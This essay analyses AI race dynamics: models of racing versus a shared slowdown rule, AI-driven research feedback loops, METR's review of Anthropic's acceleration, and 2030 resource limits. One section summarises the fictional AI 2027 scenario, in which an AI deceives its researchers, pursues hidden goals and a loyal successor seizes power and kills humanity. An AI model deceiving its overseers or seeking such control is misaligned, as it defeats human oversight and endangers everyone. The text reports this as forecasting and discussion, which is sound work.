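In Gan's model, each developer devotes a fixed share of its compute to capability research. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. At full speed, with 50% on capability research, the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Gan takes these figures from an example by the AI Futures Project and treats them as a scenario, not an estimate.

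If *x* is the percentage of compute spent on research, the takeoff lasts *T* months, where

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50/*x*).

Halving the share of a developer's compute used for research, from 50% to 25%, lengthens the takeoff only from 18 months to 22.1. This is partly because research speed grows with the square root of compute, so doubling the compute makes research only about 1.4 times as fast. The developer's total compute also doubles every six months, so a slower developer has more chips by the time it reaches each stage.

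A developer that finishes earlier gets its payoff sooner, which is worth 0.25% a month. It is also more likely to win a commercial prize, because each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.08. A developer that is a year ahead of two equally advanced rivals wins the prize 55% of the time.

But a catastrophe at any developer destroys everyone's payoff. A slower takeoff gives safety research more time, so a month's delay can reduce the total risk of catastrophe. Gan defines a developer's "hurdle" as the smallest reduction that would persuade it to accept another month of delay.

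Under a common rule all three developers arrive together, so delay does not change who wins. They lose only the 0.25%, and that is their hurdle. A racing developer controls only a third of the hazard, and slowing down also lowers its odds of winning. For *N* developers, the racing hurdle is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start affects the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three developers this is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. Most of the difference comes from the prize.

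| Arrangement | Compute spent on research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five developers race | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A pledge by one developer achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three developers cuts research to 0.06% of its compute, the others reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. They would finish in about 20 months instead of 18, according to the formula. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, and that drop is about 27% of the one a common rule would bring. A pledge by all three would not last without enforcement, because each would gain by speeding up again.

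Extra safety work does not remove this incentive. If developers all had to spend 25% of their compute on safety, they would raise their research share to 75% by taking compute away from customers, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%. Gan concludes that the White House accord, which requires audits but sets no limit on speed, will not slow the race.

In this model, publishing every discovery immediately would work as well as a common rule, because no developer could get ahead. In practice, however, publishing could speed up progress, because developers would stop repeating each other's work. It would also help foreign competitors, which the model leaves out.

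### Where the model breaks down

Gan assumes that racing developers spend 50% of their compute on research, then chooses the value of a head start that makes them do so. The model uses these inputs and the hazard figures to calculate how much slower developers would go under a common rule. The 18 and 69 months therefore depend on the 50% assumption and the hazard figures being right, and are not a measurement of how much competition speeds up AI.

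Most of the slowdown comes from fear of catastrophe. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the racing hurdle is about 7 times the common hurdle instead of 33 times. If the chance is below about 11.8%, developers would not choose 50% whatever a head start is worth, because impatience and the shared hazard alone would push them beyond it. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, as Gan notes, though those estimates are not specific to a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous. If safety did not improve with time, even a common rule would not slow anyone down.

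The calibration also fails if the takeoff would last less than about 13 months at full speed. Each month at a dangerous level of capability then carries so much risk that finishing quickly has a safety benefit of its own. Gan finds that developers would put all the compute they could into research if the value of a head start stayed at its original level.

Gan traces the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule to two causes, the prize and developers' failure to count all the hazard from their own research. The prize accounts for 91% of the difference if it is removed first, but only 39% if developers first have to count all that hazard. The two causes reinforce each other, so neither percentage is the single right one.

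Other simplifications in the model also affect how fast AI advances. Developers cannot change their research share when a rival pulls ahead. They also earn nothing from customers during the takeoff, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI need customer revenue to pay for chips. Each additional developer brings its own compute, so the table doesn't show what would happen if the same chips were divided among more companies.

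That last assumption could even reverse the comparison. If the three racing developers merged, pooled their compute and still spent half of it on research, they would have three times the chips for a single programme. Gan's formula, adjusted for the extra compute, then gives a takeoff of about 12.5 months instead of 18. A merger would slow AI down only if the merged company chose to go slower. Gan's equations imply that it would, since it would have no rival to beat and would bear all of the risk. But a company that thought the danger was negligible would not choose to slow down.

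### What a delay costs

At a rate of 15 ECI points a year, a six-week delay with no progress would leave AI capability about 1.7 points (15 × 6/52) lower than it would otherwise have been. That is a tenth of the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The faster AI advances, the more points a given number of weeks is worth. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, uses a rate of 29 points a year, taken from METR's chart of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones. At that rate, AI advances 3.3 points in six weeks and needs only three weeks to advance 1.7 points.

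Both figures are for a complete stop, but Anthropic is continuing its smaller experiments while it postpones its next pretraining run. If the postponed run accounted for 40% of the company's progress (an invented figure) and the rest continued as before, the loss over six weeks would be 0.7 points instead of 1.7.

Progress can continue for some time without better pretraining. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out eight months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has almost the same pretraining loss, yet it scores 10 points higher on Anthropic's version of the index, a rate of about 15 points a year. Anthropic probably couldn't have kept up that rate indefinitely without better pretraining, but a gap of six weeks is much shorter than eight months.

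A developer may also make up some of the progress it loses to a delay, since chips continue to arrive in the meantime. If its compute doubles every six months, it has 17% more after six weeks. In Gan's model, a complete six-week halt to capability research at the start of the takeoff delays the end by only about two weeks, because the developer has relatively few chips at that point. A halt that begins in the twelfth month delays the end by about a month.

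If gw's explanation of OpenAI's 2026 results is right, researchers kept finding improvements during the two years when the company could not scale up its pretraining, then applied many of them at once. A shared limit on large training runs could likewise lead to a burst of progress after governments lifted it, unless it also restricted research into new methods.

However, a developer can catch up only so much after a delay. Researchers can't save up ideas that depend on the results of the postponed experiment. If the developer delays every run by six weeks, it recovers little, because each delay begins before it has made up for the last. Chips that serve customers during the delay earn money but produce no research, so the developer gains only from the additional chips it has when training resumes.

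## Whether AI doing AI research makes progress accelerate

Developers increasingly use AI to do AI research. A better model speeds up the research, which then produces the next improved model sooner. If each cycle takes less time than the last, progress accelerates even if no company hires more people or buys chips any faster. Whether that has begun is the most disputed question about the speed of AI.

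### The feedback loop in one equation

Growth economists use a simple equation for research that builds on earlier research. Let *S* be the quality of a developer's software (its algorithmic efficiency) and *R* the effort it puts into research. Then

d*S*/d*t* = *S*¹⁻ᵇ*R*ᵃ.

The left-hand side is the speed at which software improves. The exponent *a* measures how much extra research effort helps, and *b* measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better. Dividing both sides by *S* gives the growth rate, *S*⁻ᵇ*R*ᵃ. If effort stays constant, growth slows as the easy ideas run out. Companies have offset this by hiring more researchers and buying more chips.

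Now suppose AI does the research and effort grows in proportion to *S*, because doubling the software's efficiency lets a developer run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing *R* with *S* gives a growth rate of *S*ᵃ⁻ᵇ. The growth rate rises if *a* is larger than *b*, stays constant if they are equal and falls if *a* is smaller.

If *b* = 1 and *a* = 1.2, each doubling of *S* multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 13% less time. If *a* = 0.7 instead, the next doubling takes about 23% longer. The table starts from a doubling time of eight months, which is close to the older estimate for algorithmic efficiency.

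| | *a* = 1.2 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| Sixth doubling | 4 months | 8 months | 23 months |
| Time for ten doublings | 46 months | 80 months | 242 months |

In the first column, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 62 months, which is impossible for any real process. The 31st doubling would take about four days, and a developer needs longer than that to train and deploy a model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time taken by one pass through the loop the generation time, and shows that growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time falls rapidly towards zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential. If each generation took six months and multiplied *S* by 2, then by 4, then by 16, *S* would soon be enormous but would be finite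 on every date.

A limited supply of chips can also slow the loop, because testing ideas takes compute. Suppose AI researchers and experiment compute matter equally, so that *R* is the square root of their product. If the stock of chips is fixed, *R* grows only with the square root of *S*, and with *a* = 1.2 and *b* = 1 the growth rate varies as *S* to the power −0.4. Each doubling then takes 32% longer than the last, instead of 13% less time. Progress would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips only if AI researchers counted for more than 83% of research effort and compute for less than 17%. If the stock of chips grew as fast as *S*, each doubling would again take 13% less time than the last.

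Nobody knows *a*, *b* or compute's share precisely. The best a forecaster can do is look inside a company where AI already does a lot of the research.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published its review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the review took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though it could use Anthropic's models for free.

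Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal staff surveys, and records of training compute, headcount, and spending on AI agents. It withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked only from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Their public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI. Scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

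The interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers errors in each model's score but not METR's choice of which models to include. When METR varied its assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR added other developers' models. According to Bot Mutiny, this may be because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low or because rivals tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

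### The unreleased models

The estimate relies on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them: Model 2, which finished training in July; Model 3, which finished in August or September; and Model 4, which finished in September or October. METR dated each model from the day most of Anthropic's employees could use it.

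Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 in the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The scores of those newer models kept climbing steeply after Mythos, which makes it less plausible that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and then returned to its old pace. The public models alone could be consistent with that explanation.

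A jump may still account for part of the result. When dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and a new slope after it, the new slope was 1.63 times the old one. That would be a large acceleration, but it would leave less for a feedback loop to explain.

### Why METR ruled out compute

METR saw the training compute records and is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute that multiplies by the same factor every year can raise the index at a steady rate, but compute could only have doubled that rate by growing faster than before. McCandlish later disclosed that most of the 2026 Claude models took little compute to train, which fits METR's conclusion.

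This rules out only one input. Anthropic also hired more people and may have spent more on experiments. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Another said people now use AI to try ideas they used to skip because each took a day or two to implement.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, though it thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

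### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could delete any non-public information from METR's roughly 100-page report, and it deleted a lot. METR could say when a conclusion depended on deleted evidence, but not what that evidence was. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the deleted material included the analysis of bottlenecks.

McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the omitted details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

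His argument is reasonable, but outsiders have to take the 80% largely on trust, whereas they can see how METR got the 1.9 and criticise it. One reason to give METR some trust is that its staff hadn't expected to find a large acceleration. Zvi adds that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who has studied the question closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

METR also listed ways it could be wrong. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on work that is hard to check. Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look more impressive. On the other hand, METR may have underestimated the gains from further automation.

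### A doubling, and a doubling due to AI

Anthropic's own statements sound more cautious than METR's. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Zvi, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 in September put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more, but also did not claim that AI had doubled the pace.

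METR and Anthropic can both be right, because they estimated different things. A total speed-up compares today's pace with the old pace, whatever the cause, while a speed-up attributable to AI compares it with the pace the company would have today if its researchers had no AI.

Suppose Anthropic used to gain 10 points a year and now gains 20. If AI caused 80% of the increase, the company would gain 12 points a year without it. The total speed-up is 20/10, or 2, and the speed-up from AI is 20/12, or 1.67. A total speed-up of 3 would imply a speed-up of 2.1 from AI, and a total of 1.3 would imply 1.2. METR's estimates are therefore compatible with AI having doubled Anthropic's pace or having increased it only a little.

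Nobody can observe whether Anthropic would have gained 12 points without AI. To calculate its share, METR assumes that Anthropic would have sped up slightly, but Anthropic could also have slowed down as improvements became harder to find. If it would have gained only 8 points without AI, AI has multiplied its pace by 2.5.

Anthropic's safety policy treats a dramatic acceleration in AI progress as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models as of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by Zvi, thinks Anthropic has now crossed it.

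METR also compared the public August report with a private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and the company said the overall figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR (2026) had already disagreed with Anthropic on the subject once, in May, when it found that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

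There is no important difference between a speed-up of 1.97 and one of 2.03, and nobody can measure it that precisely. A company that has to act once the speed-up passes 2 also has an incentive to interpret an uncertain estimate as below 2.

### Why self-reported productivity is weak evidence

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these estimates very little weight, partly because employees answered with little thought, by clicking an emoji.

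Even if the answer were accurate, we could infer little from it about how fast the company improves its models. Suppose waiting for experiments to finish takes up 45% of a research project's time, and AI makes everything else 12 times as fast. The waiting would still take 45% of the original time and the rest would take just under 5%, so the project would finish about twice as fast. Even if AI did the rest instantly, the project would be only 2.2 times as fast. The 45% is invented, but the example shows how individuals could work 12 times as fast while the company's research only doubles in speed.

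People also misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them faster. METR (2026) warned in May that people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions about AI's effects accurately, but defended surveys as a cheap supplement to better evidence.

Trials have become harder to run, however. In a newer trial that METR (2026) reported on in February, some programmers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI. If programmers leave out the tasks where AI would help them most, a trial will underestimate how much AI helps.

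### What the developers count

Records of work are better evidence than opinions. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It said this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

Kwa (2026), writing at METR, argued that this figure still implies AI more than doubles what a researcher gets done in every standard economic model he tried, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. In the simplest model of this type, eight times the code means twice the output (the cube root of 8) if coding makes up a third of a researcher's work, and 2.8 times if it makes up half. The assumption about code quality may well be false, because AI often writes long code and engineers who can get code without effort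 will ask for code that is barely worth having.

Research also doesn't speed up in proportion to researchers' productivity, because it depends on chips too. If researchers and chips matter equally, making researchers 2.8 times as productive makes research about 1.7 times as fast.

In September, Anthropic also reported that the share of its research that Claude "leads" under human supervision had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the level may be unreliable, but a rise this steep probably reflects a real increase. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps people with the other 74%, which could increase the speedup. Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi quotes, extrapolates from the trend that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and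 that the research will be close to fully automated by the end of that year. That assumes the remaining work is no harder to hand over to Claude than the first 26% was, which seems unlikely.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities. More than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to step in, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

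### The case that something else caused the acceleration

Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's records to argue that AI is much less useful in research than benchmarks suggest. At an 80% success rate, AI could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates that convert capability scores into METR-style time horizons are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one. Some gap was predictable, since METR timed generally skilled programmers and a specialist can be up to ten times as fast, but these gaps are much larger.

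This is strong evidence that AI cannot yet do research on its own. It is weaker evidence against METR's estimate, because Anthropic's staff told METR that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people, and an assistant that reliably does 15-minute jobs can save a researcher a lot of time.

Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Part of the apparent conflict between this finding and METR's 80% may be a difference in accounting. When Anthropic pays for the chips that run Claude as a research assistant, an economist can count the money as an input, and METR can count the result as a contribution from AI. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* named industrial competition as probably the biggest driver of progress in 2025, and competition could lead companies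 to spend more, including on AI labour.

The more direct challenge comes from nostalgebraist, who attributes both OpenAI's and Anthropic's acceleration to large-scale reinforcement learning. Nobody credited AI assistants with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because they weren't good enough to help much. If the same change in training explains both cases, the feedback loop isn't needed to explain Anthropic's acceleration. Epoch AI found that reasoning models across the industry improve two to three times as fast as other models, which lends this some support.

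METR also thinks causes other than AI mattered in late 2025, so the disagreement is about 2026. A feedback loop should keep raising the pace, rather than raise it once as a new training method can. nostalgebraist reads the public scores as showing roughly linear progress at Anthropic since late 2025. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, but the public cannot examine that evidence. AI assistance probably explains a good part of the current pace, because the staff interviews, the code records and the index all support this, but there is little evidence for the 80% figure in particular.

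### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Even if AI did double Anthropic's pace, the pace wouldn't necessarily double again. In the equation, a developer can speed up when AI adds to its research effort, even while *a* is smaller than *b*. If AI suddenly multiplies research effort by 4, with *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 1, the growth rate rises to 2.6 times its old level. But each later doubling of *S* takes 23% longer than the one before, and after about five doublings the growth rate is back where it started.

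Acceleration can sustain itself only if *a* exceeds *b* after allowing for the shortage of chips. In July, METR published *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, which discusses a model of whether the feedback from AI research could be strong enough to sustain acceleration. One year of faster progress at one company cannot settle this question, because it could be either a temporary boost or the start of a self-sustaining loop.

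METR found no significant bottlenecks in algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute that would stop the acceleration in the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. Zvi infers that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away if one simply extends the trend. For that to happen, AI would have to take over the tasks it currently does worst. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI cannot yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model.

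In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found from tests of public models that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

### What the loop does to leads and pauses

A feedback loop can widen the leader's advantage in capability without lengthening its lead in time. If a second developer follows the same path four months behind, it reaches every level four months after the leader, however fast progress becomes. That lead makes the leader's software 1.4 times as good as its rival's if software quality doubles every eight months, and four times as good if it doubles every two months. Being four months ahead therefore matters more when progress is faster, which gives every developer a stronger reason to race.

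The lead in time grows if the follower cannot take the same path, for instance because it has fewer chips or because the leader keeps its best research models to itself. Anthropic's reason for cutting METR's report implies that it thinks rivals could speed up by seeing how Anthropic works. Such secrecy lengthens leads and makes a slowdown harder to verify. So far, though, the loop has not kept any company in first place. OpenAI had the best models after it accelerated in 2024, but Anthropic caught up.

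A developer that pauses alone also loses more ground when progress is faster. During a six-week pause, a rival that keeps working improves its software by 13% if software quality doubles every eight months, and by 61% if it doubles every two months.

A waiting period, on the other hand, becomes more effective as the loop gets faster, because it sets a minimum generation time. Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1 and every improvement has to wait before it can help with research. The doubling times then change as follows:

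| Doubling time with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12.3 months | 13.3 months |
| 6 months | 6.3 months | 7.2 months |
| 2 months | 2.3 months | 3.1 months |

The 60-day wait lengthens a 12-month doubling by 11% and a two-month doubling by 55%. When *a* is greater than *b*, any fixed wait also prevents the runaway growth shown in the first column of the earlier table, though growth could still be faster than exponential.

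These figures probably overstate how well the rule Amodei has proposed would work, because it covers only significantly more capable models. A developer could make many small improvements, each too small to trigger the wait, and use each one immediately.

A developer that waits while its rivals don't would fall further behind as the loop speeds up. Anthropic's 14-day trial slows it only a little if its software doubles in quality once a year, but at one doubling every two months, the wait would slow it by about 13% against a rival with no such rule. Developers would also gain more from secretly breaking a shared rule.

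## How far capabilities could go by 2030 if nobody slows down

Even without an agreement to slow down, shortages of chips, electricity, data or money could slow developers before 2030. Forecasters disagree about how soon that will happen and how much AI will be able to do by 2030.

### What could run short

Chips and memory are already scarce. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, took in $89 billion from data centres in the quarter to July 2026, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026). AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which only a few companies make in large quantities. One of them, SK Hynix, said in October 2025 that it had sold its entire output for 2026. A new memory factory takes two or three years to build, so the shortage could last until about 2028.

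Electricity may become the tighter limit after that. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists the largest operating site, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. If the largest site doubled every year, it would need nearly 4 gigawatts by autumn 2028 and 15 by autumn 2030. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that a single site could obtain 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. On that estimate, the largest site could keep doubling only until early 2029 at the latest.

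Developers can spread a training run over several sites or build their own gas-fired generators, which avoids the wait for a grid connection. Sevilla and colleagues concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the tightest constraint. That is at least 2,000 times as much compute as most of the 2026 Claude models used.

Training data could run short at around the same time. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers will be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Developers can offset this shortage more easily than the others, because they can reuse text, generate new text with AI, or rely more on reinforcement learning. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts, Eli Lifland guessed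 that accounting for data would delay his dates a little, mainly where AI-generated data is a poor substitute.

The cost of experiments is a limit today. METR measured it with an "expenditure horizon", the budget below which an AI agent improves something more cheaply than a person does. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, after volunteers had already made the training 33 times as fast. METR roughly estimated that people had spent about $2,500 per 1% gain in speed. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, so people were still more cost-effective on larger budgets. The newest models, which METR did not test, may do better.

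AI assistance is expensive. According to *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September. Over 250 working days, that would come to $600,000 per researcher. More efficient models reduce the bill, but developers have to pay for experiments to find ways of making models more efficient.

Investors could also lose patience. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). At the same growth rate, they would spend $2.3 trillion in 2028 and $7.1 trillion in 2030. The 2028 figure is well above their combined 2025 revenue of about $1.6 trillion, so spending growth has to slow by about 2028 unless AI revenue becomes enormous.

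So far that revenue has grown faster than the spending. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Better algorithms reduce the cost of producing a given capability, but they also let competitors cut prices, so they may not reassure investors.

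### What slower growth in compute would cost

If these shortages reduced the growth of training compute from 4.5-fold to twofold a year while algorithmic efficiency kept growing 2.8-fold, their product would grow 5.6-fold a year instead of 12.6-fold. To make up the difference, efficiency would have to grow 6.3-fold a year, faster than the top of the range that Ho and colleagues estimated.

In the AI Futures Project's model, each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed number of points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, and so does each tenfold gain in efficiency. On that assumption, the slowdown in compute would reduce the index's growth from 15 points a year to about 10. The table shows how many points different growth rates would add between September 2026 and the end of 2030. The last column compares each gain with the 17-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

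| Points a year | Basis | Points added by the end of 2030 | GPT-5-to-Astra gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Pace before April 2024 | 35 | 2.0 |
| 10 | Compute grows only twofold a year | 44 | 2.6 |
| 15 | Recent pace of public models | 65 | 3.8 |
| 29 | Anthropic's recent pace, including unreleased models | 126 | 7.4 |

Even the slowest of these rates would add as much progress as two more steps the size of the one from GPT-5 to Astra. The shortages are therefore a reason to expect progress to slow, but not to stop. However, the estimate in the 10-point row may be too high because it assumes researchers could keep improving their methods just as fast with fewer chips for experiments.

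### *AI 2027* and its two endings

The best-known description of an uninterrupted race is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had previously written *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes that earlier scenario as a garbled but basically reasonable history of the years that followed.

In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates coding and then AI research during 2027. Late that year, its researchers find evidence that their best model is deceiving them and pursuing goals of its own. A Chinese competitor is two months behind, and a small committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to continue.

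In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using the model, which designs a successor loyal to it. That successor gains control of much of the economy and the military, and kills humanity in 2030. In the slowdown ending, the committee withdraws the model and the US government gives OpenBrain its American rivals' computing power, so it can slow down without losing its lead. The researchers build a safer superintelligence by going back to models whose reasoning they can read, but a handful of people end up with extraordinary power.

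In the slowdown ending, the race would at first still count as uninterrupted under the six-month rule, because the Chinese company, a leading developer, continues. The race stops only when the two countries later make a deal.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors intended the AI 2027 scenario as a prediction to be tested, not a recommendation. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and that a specific story can be useful even if it is unlikely. The scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when they began writing. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI forecasts, dismissed the scenario as science fiction, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026).

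### How the scenario has held up

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. The graders calculated that at this rate, takeoff would start 32 months after the scenario's publication instead of 21 (21 / 0.65), or in about December 2027. They then moved the start to mid-2028 because they expected growth in compute and staff to slow.

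The 65% figure comes from averaging categories of predictions. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, but compute then gets nearly half the weight, because seven of the 15 predictions were about it. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the grade mostly reflected benchmarks and data-centre construction, while the extra research speed AI gave developers was only 17% of what the scenario predicted. A reply on the blog pointed out that the leading companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's figure.

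By August, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI progress was running at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. It acknowledged that China had not merged its AI companies into one national effort, which the scenario had predicted for mid-2026. In the scenario, the leading company, OpenBrain, was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but according to the February grading, the lead among the top US companies was no more than two months. A company with so small a lead can slow down less than OpenBrain could before a rival catches up.

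### Why the fast forecasts moved to 2027

The project has moved its dates both later and earlier. In early 2026 it forecast fully automated coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to HotNews.ro. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

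Such dates are sensitive to the assumptions behind them, as one of the project's simpler methods shows. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain would have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in the spring of 2028. If AI made programmers only 1.04 times as fast in August, which he considered roughly the lower bound, it would arrive in the spring of 2030. If AI made them twice as fast but the gain doubled every 3.6 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggest, it would arrive in late 2027.

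The group moved its forecast dates again because of METR's study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from the study that AI had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which would be five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In November, all of them expected 2027 to bring a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

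They used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| The project's full model, restricted to runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the trend in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in research speed per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the automation levels that Anthropic reports | Late 2027 |
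| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The close agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Such a surprising result could mean the model was wrong, but it is also a reason to doubt the measurement. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's total speed-up were only 1.3-fold, in which case most of the forecasts in the table would be too early.

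Developers' own targets and predictions are similarly ambitious. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though Altman described this as an internal goal that the company might completely fail to reach, according to HotNews.ro. Anthropic predicted in 2025 that "powerful AI", at the level of a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, could arrive by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research gave the company credit for making a prediction but thought it unlikely to come true. It still looks unlikely, since AI at Anthropic mainly assists people.

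### The case for slower progress

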